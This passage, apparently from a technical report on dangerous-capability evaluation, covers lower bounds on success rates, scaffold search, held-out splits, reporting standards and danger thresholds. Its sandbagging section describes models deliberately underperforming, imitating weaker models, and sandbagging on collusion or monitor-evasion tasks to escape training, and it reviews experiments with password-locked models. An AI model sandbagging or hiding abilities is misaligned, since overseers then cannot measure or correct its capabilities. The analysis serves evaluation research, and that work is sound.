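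Such informative tasks are useful for screening but unsuitable for the final bound. They leave out tasks that nearly every scaffold passes or fails, so the score doesn't estimate the success rate over the whole task population. They can also give a misleading cost estimate. Srinivasan and Menzies found that choosing only tasks of medium difficulty made a full software evaluation look about 20% cheaper than it was, because agents spent more on the hardest tasks.

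### How staged search has performed

Shi and colleagues tested sequential halving on 30 candidate prompts for each of 12 language tasks, with a total budget of 150 evaluations. For both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the prompts it chose were on average 15% more accurate than those chosen by testing every prompt equally. The advantage of adaptive methods shrank as the budget grew, and at 30 evaluations per prompt all the methods found equally good prompts. The models are old and the tasks are short, but the pattern makes sense, because careful allocation matters most when there are few runs.

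Srinivasan and Menzies replayed records of 34 agent runs on 48 real software tasks to see how much a cheaper search would have cost. Running everything had cost about $5,400. Their target was to choose an acceptable agent 80% of the time. An agent was acceptable if it met a cost limit and its accuracy could not be distinguished in the data from that of the best agent within the limit. Successive halving reached the target for $354, or 6.55% of the full cost, while testing all agents on randomly chosen tasks cost $756.

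That target is lenient. With only 48 tasks, an agent that scored 14.6 points below the leader still counted as indistinguishable from it. With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving found the highest-scoring affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, but on average its choices scored just 1.4 points below that agent. An evaluator who needs a high bound may find that gap acceptable. The replay also assumed that the searcher knew the cost of each run in advance. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on only four of the seven benchmarks, down from six and a tie on the seventh.

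Luo and colleagues tested scaffolds in stages while an AI model was still inventing them. Their program ran the first 10 of about 80 scaffolds on all 300 search tasks and the rest on 60 each. The scaffolds then went through four rounds of halving, on 30, 60, 120 and 300 tasks, with earlier results reused where possible. This took about half as many runs as testing every scaffold on every task. Average scores on separate test tasks were slightly higher than with full testing, at 0.708 against 0.697 with one search program and 0.723 against 0.709 with another, but with only three repeats of each search, the difference could be chance. Skipping the final rounds saved more runs but lowered the average test score by 1.7 points.

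*Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that keeps the current best scaffold in every round and replaces it only if a new one scores higher on the same tasks. The paper reports finding near-optimal candidates with 60% fewer validation runs. An evaluator can likewise keep a strong public scaffold in the search to the end, so that a new scaffold can't displace it with a lucky score after 10 tasks.

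None of these studies measured a dangerous capability or computed a lower bound for the winning specification. They support using staged search to find good specifications efficiently, which is enough if the evaluator computes the bound in a separate step.

### Specifications that pay off only at large budgets

To save money, an evaluator might screen candidate specifications with a small token budget and give only the finalists the full budget. This works only if the candidates rank in the same order at both budgets.

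McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones and found that which approach scores higher can depend on the total budget. On FrontierMath, the ten runs did better only once the total budget reached 9 to 10 million tokens, and on SWE-Bench Pro only at 23 to 30 million. An evaluator who screened both approaches at 5 million tokens would have dropped the ten-run approach, although it scored higher on average at the full budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten runs were already ahead at about 219,000 tokens, so the same screen would have kept them.

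Other specifications probably have the same weakness. A scaffold that plans, delegates and checks its work may use most of a small token budget before it makes any progress. The evaluator should therefore screen on fewer tasks and keep the full token budget for each run. Some of the screening tasks should be long, since a scaffold that helps only after hours of work won't improve results on ten-minute tasks.

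Giving each candidate an equal amount of money causes a similar problem. In the version of successive halving that Srinivasan and Menzies tested, expensive agents completed fewer tasks for the same money. At tight budgets, the program could eliminate an agent before getting any results from it. Giving each candidate the same number of tasks avoids this but costs more.

If full-budget screening would take too much computing, the evaluator can split the budget between several searches. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes Hyperband, a method designed for tuning machine-learning models. With a maximum of 81 units of computing per candidate, one search starts 81 candidates on 1 unit each and keeps the best third in each round. Another gives 5 candidates the full 81 units each, and three more searches fall in between. A specification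 that starts slowly can survive in the searches with fewer candidates.

For a dangerous-capability evaluation, a simple version would reserve two or three places in the final round for expensive specifications that experts expect to do well, regardless of their early scores. This prevents the early rounds from eliminating combinations of factors that need a large budget to work. It doesn't affect the bound's validity if the bound is computed on held-out data.

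### Choosing a design

The following recommendations come from the calculations above, not from a trial on dangerous-capability tasks. A low cost means about $10 a run, and a high cost means hundreds of dollars or more.

| Tasks | Cost of a run | Plausible factors | Recommended design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | Any | Any | Pick up to three specifications using evidence from other tasks. Run them on every task and use a simultaneous bound. |
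| About 100 | Low | Up to four | Run all 16 on–off combinations on every task and use a simultaneous bound. |
| About 100 | Low | Five or more, with every candidate written in advance | Search in stages over all 100 tasks. Use a simultaneous bound that counts every candidate. |
| About 100 | Low | Five or more, with new candidates expected along the way | Search in stages on 40 tasks and compute the bound on the other 60. |
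| About 100 | High | Any | Have experts propose two or three specifications. Compare them on 20 tasks and compute the bound for the winner on the other 80. |
| 300 or more | Low | Five or more | Search in stages on 100 tasks and compute the bound on the rest. |

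## What a selection method can and cannot certify

Suppose an evaluator follows one of these designs, and the model passes 18 of 60 held-out tasks under the chosen specification. Each genuine pass proves that the model can do that task under that specification, though it might fail the same task on the next run.

Together, the 18 passes support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate p(s) is at least 0.20. This claim applies only to the task population the evaluator sampled and the scoring rule used. If the rule passes any run that retrieves the secret string, the bound covers retrieving the string but not avoiding alarms, which a real intruder would also have to do.

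More tasks can raise the confidence, but never to 100%, because even a specification with a true rate of 0.01 has a tiny chance of passing every task in the sample. A finite sample can therefore prove that the rate is above zero, but not that it is above any particular positive number. For 60 passes out of 60, the exact lower bound is 0.95 if the evaluator accepts a 5% error rate, 0.79 at one in a million, and zero if no error is acceptable.

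No selection method can show how far 0.20 is from reachable capability, R. Two models could both have a true rate of 0.30 under each of the evaluator's 20 specifications, even if the first never does better under any specification and the second reaches 0.90 with a scaffold that the evaluator didn't try. Apart from chance, the two models would produce the same scores on every split and fold, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish them by any calculation based on those scores and would need a run with the missing scaffold.

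Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of these flaws in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. An evaluator with only the first scaffold could have measured the 5% rate very precisely and still not known that the model could reach 71% with a different one.

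### Bounding a maximum and estimating it

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. In this framework, a task consists of a distribution of items, such as prompts or machines to attack, and a judge that turns the model's output into a result. A capability is any quantity that depends only on the model's results across the family, such as its average loss on each task or its worst average loss on any task. The evaluator may choose each query based on earlier results and, for every model in some class, must estimate the capability to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

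Their first result concerns m environments, each with its own distribution of items. If the environments have nothing in common, estimating the model's average loss in every one of them to within ε takes on the order of m/ε² samples, because each environment needs its own sample of about 1/ε² items.

Estimating only the worst loss takes as much evaluation as estimating the loss in every environment. Suppose the average loss is 0.50 in every environment except one unknown environment, where it might be 0.70. An evaluator who skips an environment can't rule out that it is the exception.

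The same mathematics applies to specifications if they replace environments and success replaces loss. The worst loss then becomes the highest success rate, so estimating that rate to within ε across m unrelated specifications takes on the order of m/ε² runs. But a lower bound on R requires only good data on one specification that the actor could use, not an estimate of the maximum.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a 95% lower bound with a margin of 0.10 takes about 150 runs of one specification. Estimating the true rates of 20 specifications, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.10, takes about 334 runs of each, or 6,700 in total. For 200 specifications, the total is about 90,000. The lower bound still takes about 150 runs, provided the evaluator chose the specification using other tasks.

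Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, prove a similar asymmetry for comparisons with a threshold. They study the smallest of several averages, but the result also applies to the largest. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether any of 20 specifications has a true rate above 0.50, with at most a 5% chance of a wrong answer. If the best specification has a rate of 0.70, their formula gives a minimum of about 32 runs on average, all on that specification. If all 20 have a rate of 0.30, the minimum is about 32 runs of each on average, or 644 in total, because answering "no" requires ruling out every specification.

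The 32-run figure is optimistic because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which specification is best. Kaufmann and colleagues show that even an optimal method has to try every candidate to some extent. After 644 runs, the "no" covers only the 20 specifications tested, and the actor may have others.

#### When environments can share samples

If environments overlap, one set of samples can serve several of them. The evaluator draws items from a single distribution q and weights each result by how much more often the item occurs in a given environment than in q. Wu and colleagues measure the cost of this with the χ² divergence between an environment p and q:

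χ²(p‖q) = Σ (p(z)/q(z) − 1)² × q(z)

The sum runs over all items z. For a given q, some environment has the largest divergence. V is the smallest that the evaluator can make this largest divergence by choosing q well. The number of samples needed is then at most on the order of:

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

If every environment draws equally from half the items in a common pool, sampling evenly from the whole pool keeps V at or below 1, even with hundreds of environments. The cost then grows only with the logarithm of m.

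This can save a lot of work when an evaluator wants bounds for several kinds of target, but it doesn't help with specifications. Each run uses only one scaffold, so the distributions never overlap. For m such distributions, V is m − 1, and the work is again proportional to m.

Wu and colleagues' method can handle infinitely many environments if each is close to one of a finite set, because a small change in the mix of items changes the average loss only slightly. This guarantee doesn't extend to specifications, because a small change to one can change the score a lot. For example, changing two scaffold settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

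The m/ε² result is a worst case over all possible models. Real specifications are usually related, and a proof of how closely their success rates track one another might allow far fewer runs. It's hard to see what such a proof could be based on for scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

### Claims about every task

An average can hide rare exceptions, which matter when an evaluator claims that a model never does something. Wu and colleagues' second result concerns such claims. They represent the model as a function that takes a string of n bits and returns 1 if the model fails on that input and 0 otherwise. The evaluator must estimate how many of the 2ⁿ inputs make the model fail.

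There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. Suppose one model never fails and another fails on 2,001 consecutive inputs somewhere in the range. An evaluator who tests 137 million inputs has at most a 25% chance of hitting one of the failures. Otherwise, both models answer every tested input correctly, and no single estimate of the number of failures can be within 1,000 of the truth for both.

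Wu and colleagues prove that no method of choosing queries avoids this problem, even if the number of queries allowed exceeds the length of a full description of the function. The faulty function is simple, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved any.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a score of 1 could mean that a prompt gets the model to reveal how to make a weapon. Millions of refusals would show that such prompts are rare in the population the evaluator sampled, but not that none exist, and an adversary searching for one could still find it. Lower bounds on a success rate avoid this problem because the rate is an average over a population, which random sampling can estimate well.

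An evaluator with extra knowledge about the model may be able to make a claim about every input. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, a model that computes the wrong one would pass 20 random tests only about once in a million times. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for language models.

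### Whether the elicitation gap absorbs sampling error

In the first 20-candidate example, the inflated score of 0.43 was still a true lower bound because the elicitation gap exceeded the sampling error. An evaluator might argue that this is usually true, since testers tend to under-elicit models, and that selection bias is therefore harmless in practice.

Whether that holds depends on the size of the gap. For 20 equal specifications with true rates of 0.30, tested on 40 tasks with independent errors, the chances of a false bound are:

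| Elicitation gap | Reachable capability | Chance that the best raw score is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 99% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 73% |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 26% |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 5% |

The argument is therefore correct in some cases. The raw score is about as reliable as an ordinary 95% bound when the gap is 0.20, but it is wrong nearly three times out of four when the gap is 0.10. A lower bound from held-out tasks is wrong at most 5% of the time in every row.

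The evaluator can't tell from the data which row applies. Knowing the gap would require knowing R, and an evaluator who knew R wouldn't need a lower bound.

Partial knowledge of the gap doesn't make the argument valid either. Suppose the evaluator has good evidence that some scaffold would add at least 20 points. If they can get that scaffold, they should run it and report a bound on its success rate. If the evidence comes from other models, such as the near doubling of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified with a better scaffold, it supports a forecast about this model, which may be reasonable but doesn't have the bound's 5% error rate.

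The argument also works best when elicitation is worst. The more capability an evaluator fails to elicit, the more likely it is that an inflated score is still a valid lower bound. If two evaluators both report a raw score of 0.43, the argument therefore provides more support for the score from the one who tried less hard.

### What a clean sheet shows

Many dangerous-capability tests end without a single success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls this result a clean sheet and examines what it certifies about an actor who makes many attempts.

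Even if the model performs as well as it can, an evaluation with no successes is weak evidence that an actor who can keep trying would also fail. After 100 independent failures at a task, the 95% upper limit on the success rate per attempt is about 3%. At that rate, an actor who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that 100 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, the evaluator would need about 5,840 failures in a row.

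*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) generalises this point. For any fixed budget, if the true rate of harm is low enough, observing no harms can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The paper concludes that, in such cases, the field should require other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

The number of failures needed also depends on how much progress the actor keeps after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model a task as a chain of milestones, some of which act as checkpoints. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each succeeds 10% of the time. If every failure sends the actor back to the beginning, an attempt at the whole attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries. If the actor can save their progress after each step, they finish after an average of 30 tries at individual steps. An evaluator who always starts from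 the beginning could easily record 100 failures on an attack that this actor would usually complete in far fewer tries.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging lowers a model's measured success rate, and the lower bound falls with it. The bound stays valid because R does not fall. For example, sandbagging might reduce a valid bound of 0.20 to 0.05, which would also be valid. A model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks unless the grader accepts a false success.

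The same behaviour invalidates a claim of inability. The model may have failed because it couldn't do the task or because it chose not to, and the score would be the same. Testing more tasks would make the evaluator more certain of the score without making either explanation more likely. Combining several kinds of evidence runs into the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, that strategy shapes everything the evaluator observes, which limits how much the combined observations can reveal.

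#### Mahran's one-sided bound

In an October 2026 preprint, Mahran explains this asymmetry by what the evaluator and the model can each tell apart. Suppose an evaluator grades worked solutions only by their final answers. One model also detects flawed reasoning but replies as if it hadn't, while another can't detect the flaws. The evaluator can't distinguish the two models because their replies are identical.

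A third model misreads every 8 as a 3, so it must give the same reply to two solutions that are identical except that one ends in 8 and the other in 3. If the evaluator tests both and they need different replies, the model fails at least one. A perfect result therefore shows that the model can tell apart any tested solutions that need different replies. This is only a lower bound, because the model may also be able to make distinctions that the evaluator doesn't test.

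The proof assumes that the model's reply depends only on how it perceives the current input, not on earlier ones, and it counts any randomness as part of the input. To be sure of finding every shortfall, the evaluator has to test every input, which Mahran acknowledges is infeasible. The proof also shows only that a way to conceal the ability exists. A real model might fail to find it, might wrongly predict what its evaluator expects, or might have no tendency to hide anything.

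Mahran's floor also differs from a lower bound on a success rate. A program that copies its input back distinguishes all inputs but may be unable to do any useful task. Distinguishing inputs is necessary for competence but not sufficient, so an evaluator who wants to bound p(s) still has to count successes on the tasks.

If a capable model imitates a weaker one exactly, no test of their behaviour can tell them apart, because both give the same replies to everything. This result matters most for safety, and it depends on little of the theory. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour must assume that the model is cooperating before it can claim that the model lacks an ability. Methods that change the model, such as fine-tuning, might still tell the two apart, and the result doesn't show that any current model can imitate a weaker one perfectly.

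#### Training the sandbagging away

A developer can try to remove sandbagging by training the model to do well on some dangerous tasks and then testing it on others. Clymer, of Redwood Research, describes how this can go wrong. The developer collects ten varied tasks, such as colluding with another AI system or evading a monitor, and splits them at random into five for training and five for testing. The model sandbags only on collusion, which may be especially important to its plans. If collusion is among the test tasks, the model is never trained to do well on it, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the model can't collude.

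If the model sandbags on one task out of ten, a random split into halves has a 50% chance of putting that task in the test half. If it sandbags on two, the chance that both land in the test half is 22%, and for three it is 8%. A random split makes the two halves similar only when there are many tasks of each kind. The developer therefore needs a separate reason to believe that a model that sandbags on the test tasks would also sandbag in training.

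The same split does not invalidate a lower bound. If the model deliberately fails the collusion task, its score on the five test tasks falls by up to 20 percentage points, which only makes the bound less useful.

Experiments by UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic support Clymer's concern. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them among ordinary models. The second team classified only one of five models correctly when it could not train them, and two of five when it could. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But for a model that underperformed on only one kind of task, training on other tasks had almost no effect.

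Evaluators therefore have good reason to train on the dangerous task itself when they can. This training works only if they have correct examples or can recognise a good answer. Barnett and Thiergart note that this rules out abilities no human has, such as finding a type of security flaw that nobody has seen before. The sandbagging models were also password-locked, which may have made their underperformance easier to undo.

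### From test tasks to real harm

A bound on test tasks becomes a bound on harm only if success on the tasks carries over to the real activity. We can't check this by splitting the tasks into development and held-out sets, however we split them, because both sets come from the same source. If that source differs from the real activity, both sets differ from it in the same way.

Suppose 80% of the machines in the invented hacking test run out-of-date software. Under the chosen specification, the model breaks into 36% of those and 6% of the rest, so its true success rate on the test population is 0.30. If only 20% of real targets are out of date, its success rate against them is 0.12. The held-out bound of 0.20 is correct for the test population but too high for real targets. A new split or more folds would give much the same bound.

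An evaluator who knows both proportions can correct for this by weighting the results, as Wu and colleagues do for overlapping environments. The estimate is less accurate, because only 20% of the test machines represent 80% of the real targets. By their formula, the evaluator might need about 3.25 times as many tasks for the same accuracy (0.2²/0.8 + 0.8²/0.2 = 3.25). Weighting can't help if the test leaves out an important kind of target. If no machine in the test has a defender who notices the intrusion and responds, the results don't measure capability against machines that have one.

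Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the whole task family, but nobody has a complete list of tasks for real attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, distinguishes several kinds of validity that a test needs. Content validity means that the tasks cover the relevant activity, while predictive and ecological validity mean that the scores support claims about future or deployed behaviour. A test can produce the same score every time and still leave out part of what it should measure, so a narrow confidence interval is not evidence of any of these kinds of validity.

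How a test must relate to the dangerous task depends on whether the test is meant to show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, consider the claim that a model is safe because it failed a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the dangerous one. This inference works only if anyone who can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. It would fail if there were an unexpected way to do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. A lower bound on harm requires the converse, that anyone who can do the proxy can also do the dangerous task.

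Few proxy tests provide good evidence both that a model has a dangerous capability if it passes and that it lacks the capability if it fails. A written virology exam might cover knowledge that a weapon-maker needs, so failing it would be somewhat reassuring, but passing it doesn't show that anyone could grow a virus in a laboratory. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network, that is strong evidence that it could break into the company. Failing to do so shows much less, since a real attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password.

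*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes how one weak point can limit a system in practice even while its benchmark scores rise. If an attack has five stages and the test covers four, a model that passes all four may still be unable to complete the attack. Tests can also underestimate a system, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that it may perform much better in real conditions because the test tasks were too narrow or ruled out approaches that the evaluators hadn't considered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on the International AI Safety Report to argue that gaps between testing and deployment can cause tests to overstate a system's practical performance or miss important behaviour, but don't prove that a hidden dangerous ability exists.

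Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their certificates rest on an assumption that the test itself doesn't check. A test with no successes limits the risk in deployment only if, whatever has happened so far, the real chance of success at each step is no higher than it was in the test. A lower bound on real harm requires the chance to be no lower in reality than in the test, and this can't be checked from the test results either. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as exercises against defended networks or studies of how much the model helps people with realistic work.

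## Reporting the bound and comparing it with a danger threshold

A reader who learns only that a model "succeeds at least 20% of the time" can't tell who could reach that rate, on what kind of task, or whether 20% was the luckiest of many results. In the invented case, the evaluator tried 20 specifications on 40 development tasks. The winner then passed 18 of 60 held-out tasks, which gives a 95% lower bound of 0.20. To judge that bound, a reader needs ten pieces of information:

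| What to state | What the reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Actor | Whether the actor could use everything in the specification |
| Task population | Which kinds of target the bound covers |
| Specification | Whether someone else could repeat the test |
| Number of candidates tried | How widely the evaluator searched, and how large the selection bias could be |
| Split | Whether the evaluator chose and scored the specification on different tasks |
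| Runs | How many independent results the score contains |
| Excluded and repeated runs | Whether the evaluator removed inconvenient results |
| Observed score | How much of the score the margin takes away |
| Lower bound | Which confidence level and formula the evaluator used |
| Known omissions | What might let the actor do better |

Leaving out even one of these can hide a serious error. If the evaluator dropped ten of the failed held-out tasks as "unsuitable", the score would rise to 18 out of 50 and the exact bound would rise from 0.20 to 0.25. A reader who saw only the score and the bound would have no reason to suspect that tasks had been dropped.

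### What the reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts from government, companies and research. Its checklist covers the threat model, the number of test items, the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. It also covers which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, so a reader can see whether the developer set this threshold before or after seeing the score.

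The checklist has no separate item for the number of specifications tried or for the split between development and held-out tasks. A developer could therefore try 20 specifications on the same tasks, report the best score with a detailed description of that specification and an ordinary confidence interval, and still meet the standard. McCaslin and colleagues say they assess the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation.

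*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also advises splitting the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the tasks used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

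Those proportions suit an evaluator who wants to find a strong specification better than one who wants a high lower bound. A score of 0.30 would give a bound of 0.14 with 20 of the 100 tasks held out, 0.17 with 30, and 0.20 with 60. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of each set usually matters more. A dangerous-capability evaluator also needs guidance on interpreting results and on testing AI agents. The network's guidance doesn't cover interpretation, and it covers agent testing only in passing, although many of its practices apply there.

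In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance in January 2026, with separate parts on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network built on this draft. A second NIST document applied a family of statistical models called GLMMs to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases GLMMs measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. More precise intervals would help an evaluator with few tasks, but they don't correct for having picked the best of several specifications.

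The EU Code of Practice mainly addresses the quality of the evaluation. According to the network's summary, signatories must match elicitation to potential misusers and show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluator meant to measure rather than a flaw in the test, and external validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. Reporting the ten items above would provide much of the material needed to show internal validity and reproducibility, but external validity would need separate evidence.

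### What published studies disclose

Most academic papers report far less than this. For *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and identified 18,574 papers that tested named language models, mostly on applied work such as medicine, law, education and coding. They could read the full text of 4,766, and for 3,052 of those they could determine which settings applied to the model, such as reasoning mode, tools, scaffold and prompting strategy. Only 36 of the 3,052 papers (1.18%) reported every setting that applied.

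About 72% of papers described the prompting strategy, but only 21% of papers that tested a reasoning model stated whether reasoning was on, and only 5.6% of papers that tested a model able to use tools stated whether the model had access to tools. Only 18% gave the date of the test. The share of papers with complete reporting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

A language model extracted the information behind these figures, and full text was available for only about a quarter of the papers. The papers concern ordinary uses rather than dangerous capabilities, so developers' safety reports may be better or worse. The audit also doesn't show that any paper's result was wrong, since Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests.

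If a paper doesn't mention tools, readers can't tell whether a model that failed would have succeeded with them, or whether a particular actor could repeat a reported success.

A smaller audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), found two problems that matter especially for tests of agents. Some papers reported results from part of a benchmark as if they covered all of it. Others reported scores on the same benchmark from different scaffolds without identifying the scaffold version. Cost was the most poorly reported item in the audit, and without it a reader can't judge whether the actor could afford the specification.

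### How pre-registration helps

Pre-registration means writing down a study's plan and depositing it with someone else, usually in a time-stamped archive, before collecting the data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase procedure for AI evaluations, with registration after the third phase. By then, the evaluator has fixed the goals, the tests and the analysis but has not run the model. The evaluator may still depart from the plan, but registration makes any departures visible, and the final report explains each one.

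The plan can stay private, which matters when the tasks could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that the developer give a report's sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

An evaluator who is still developing specifications can't list them all in advance, but can register in two steps. Before development begins, they register the actor, the task population, the split, the danger threshold and the rule for excluding runs. After the search ends, they register the frozen specification and only then run the held-out tasks. If they later freeze four more specifications and test each on the same tasks, the archive will contain five entries, so readers will know that a single "95%" bound understates the chance of error.

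The network goes further and defines pre-registration as preparing and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before the evaluator starts work on the model. An evaluator who has already written "if the bound is at or above 0.50, the model has crossed the threshold" has less room to reinterpret a bound of 0.51.

*Frontier Lag* shows what registration can reveal. Gringras and Salahshoor had predicted that papers with negative conclusions about AI would test models further behind the best available, and they reported that the data did not support this. They also disclosed that they had replaced the language model named in their registered plan with a cheaper one. When a paper has no registered plan, readers can't tell whether it has left out facts like these.

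Registration can't stop an evaluator from running the tests secretly and registering the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that review of a public plan discourages this, because a reviewer may ask for changes that the finished study doesn't contain. They cite evidence from other sciences that pre-registration tends to reduce false positives, but they don't test whether it makes AI evaluations more accurate. Their worked examples mostly apply the procedure to studies that others had already completed.

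### A sample statement

For the invented case, a complete statement might read as follows. Every detail in it is invented.

> The actor is a criminal who can write software, pays for access to the public version of the model, can spend up to $100 per target, and can't change the model's weights. The tasks represent break-ins to small company networks that would take an expert up to eight hours. The evaluator drew 100 of these tasks at random, each with a different vulnerable program. A run passes if the model retrieves a secret string from the target machine. The evaluator wrote 20 specifications and ran each once on 40 randomly chosen development tasks. The best passed 17 of the 40. It uses a public scaffold with a command line and a web browser, maximum reasoning effort, a budget of 50 million tokens, and one attempt per task. The appendix gives the exact model version, prompts and code,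 and the results of the other 19 specifications. The evaluator registered the best specification, the scoring rule and the formula for the bound before running the other 60 tasks once each. The model passed 18 of the 60 (0.30). The evaluator excluded no tasks, but repeated two runs that a server failure had interrupted before the model took any action. Two reviewers read all 18 passing transcripts and found no false successes. The exact binomial method gives a 95% lower bound of 0.20, so the evaluator concludes that this actor can succeed on at least 20% of the task population. The evaluator did not test jailbreaks, repeated attempts, larger token budgets, or scaffolds that use several copies of the model, each of which could raise the success rate. No target had a defender who responded to intrusions, so real networks may be harder to break into. The bound is below the developer's threshold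 of 0.50, but this does not show that the actor would stay below the threshold.

The statement includes the development score so that readers can see the drop from 0.425 to 0.30, but the score is not used to calculate the bound.

### The threshold rule

Suppose the developer has committed to stronger safeguards if the actor can succeed on at least half of the task population. If the lower bound is 0.50 or higher, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed. On 60 held-out tasks, the exact bound reaches 0.50 at 37 passes, a score of 62%.

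A lower bound below the danger threshold of 0.50 doesn't show that the model's capability is below the threshold. Even if the model had passed none of the 60 tasks, the 95% upper limit on its success rate, just under 5%, would apply only to the specification used. The model could still succeed much more often under a better one.

The rule therefore has three outcomes:

| Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|
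| The lower bound is at or above the threshold | Treat the threshold as crossed |
| The lower bound is below the threshold, and untested elicitation could plausibly close the gap | The developer can't rule the capability out |
| An upper limit stays below the threshold after adding a margin for untested elicitation, with a separate argument that the margin is large enough | Treat the threshold as not crossed, and retest as techniques improve |

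With a bound of 0.20, the invented case falls in the middle row, so the developer can improve the elicitation or apply the safeguards anyway.

Setting the threshold is a separate problem. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The developer identifies the easiest ways the model could help an attacker, chooses tasks that stand in for them, and tests whether the model lets a less skilled attacker perform as well as a more skilled one. One of the paper's example claims is that the model did not score above the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". If apprentices pass half of the invented tasks, the threshold is 0.50.

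Goemans and colleagues deliberately use a qualitative threshold for the top-level claim that the cyber risk is acceptable. They think that nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably, and that linking test scores to a number for risk would suggest more rigour than exists. A lower bound of 0.55 on the tasks would therefore show that the model had passed the apprentice mark, but not how much the risk of an attack had risen. They also recommend listing how each step of the argument could fail, and an evaluator can start that list with the report's known omissions.

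#### How developers reach their judgements

OpenAI's August announcement about Astra, made when the company had a reason to act but did not yet have proof, fits the middle row of the table. Its September conclusion fits the first row.

Other judgements have relied on comparisons. OpenAI compared the specially trained gpt-oss with o3, so any elicitation gap in its earlier judgement of o3 carries over to its judgement of gpt-oss. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR fell back on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. Both conclusions rested on more than one score, so a reader would need the evidence for each part to check them.

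Carro and colleagues criticise recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, for giving very little of this information. Some of the largest developers rarely explain in their cards why they chose the tests they report, or whether they ran others and left them out, so a reader can't tell whether a score near a threshold was typical or selected. The criticism covers system cards in general, not only the sections on dangerous capabilities.

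### Safety margins for untested elicitation

A safety margin is an allowance for how much better the actor might do than the evaluator did. It should be added to an upper limit on the tested specification's success rate, because the lower bound is likely to be below the true rate. For 18 passes out of 60, the 95% upper limit is about 0.41, which is 9 percentage points below the threshold of 0.50. To claim that the model is below the threshold, the developer would have to argue that no specification available to the actor would raise the success rate by 9 percentage points or more.

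An evaluator can estimate the margin from earlier models. Suppose the evaluator has records of 19 similar models for which someone later found a better specification, and the largest gain was 25 points. If the new model is no different in kind from the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest gain, so the chance that the new model's gain will exceed 25 points is at most 5%. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but reaching 5% requires 19 earlier models. With nine, the chance is at most 10%.

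Adding 25 points to 0.41 gives 0.66, well above the threshold, so the developer couldn't rule the capability out. The combined chance of error would be up to 10%, because the upper limit and the margin can each be wrong 5% of the time.

The new model probably differs from the earlier ones. Newer models tend to benefit more from large token budgets, so past gains may understate the new model's gain. The recorded gains also come from the best specification found so far, and an actor may be able to do better.

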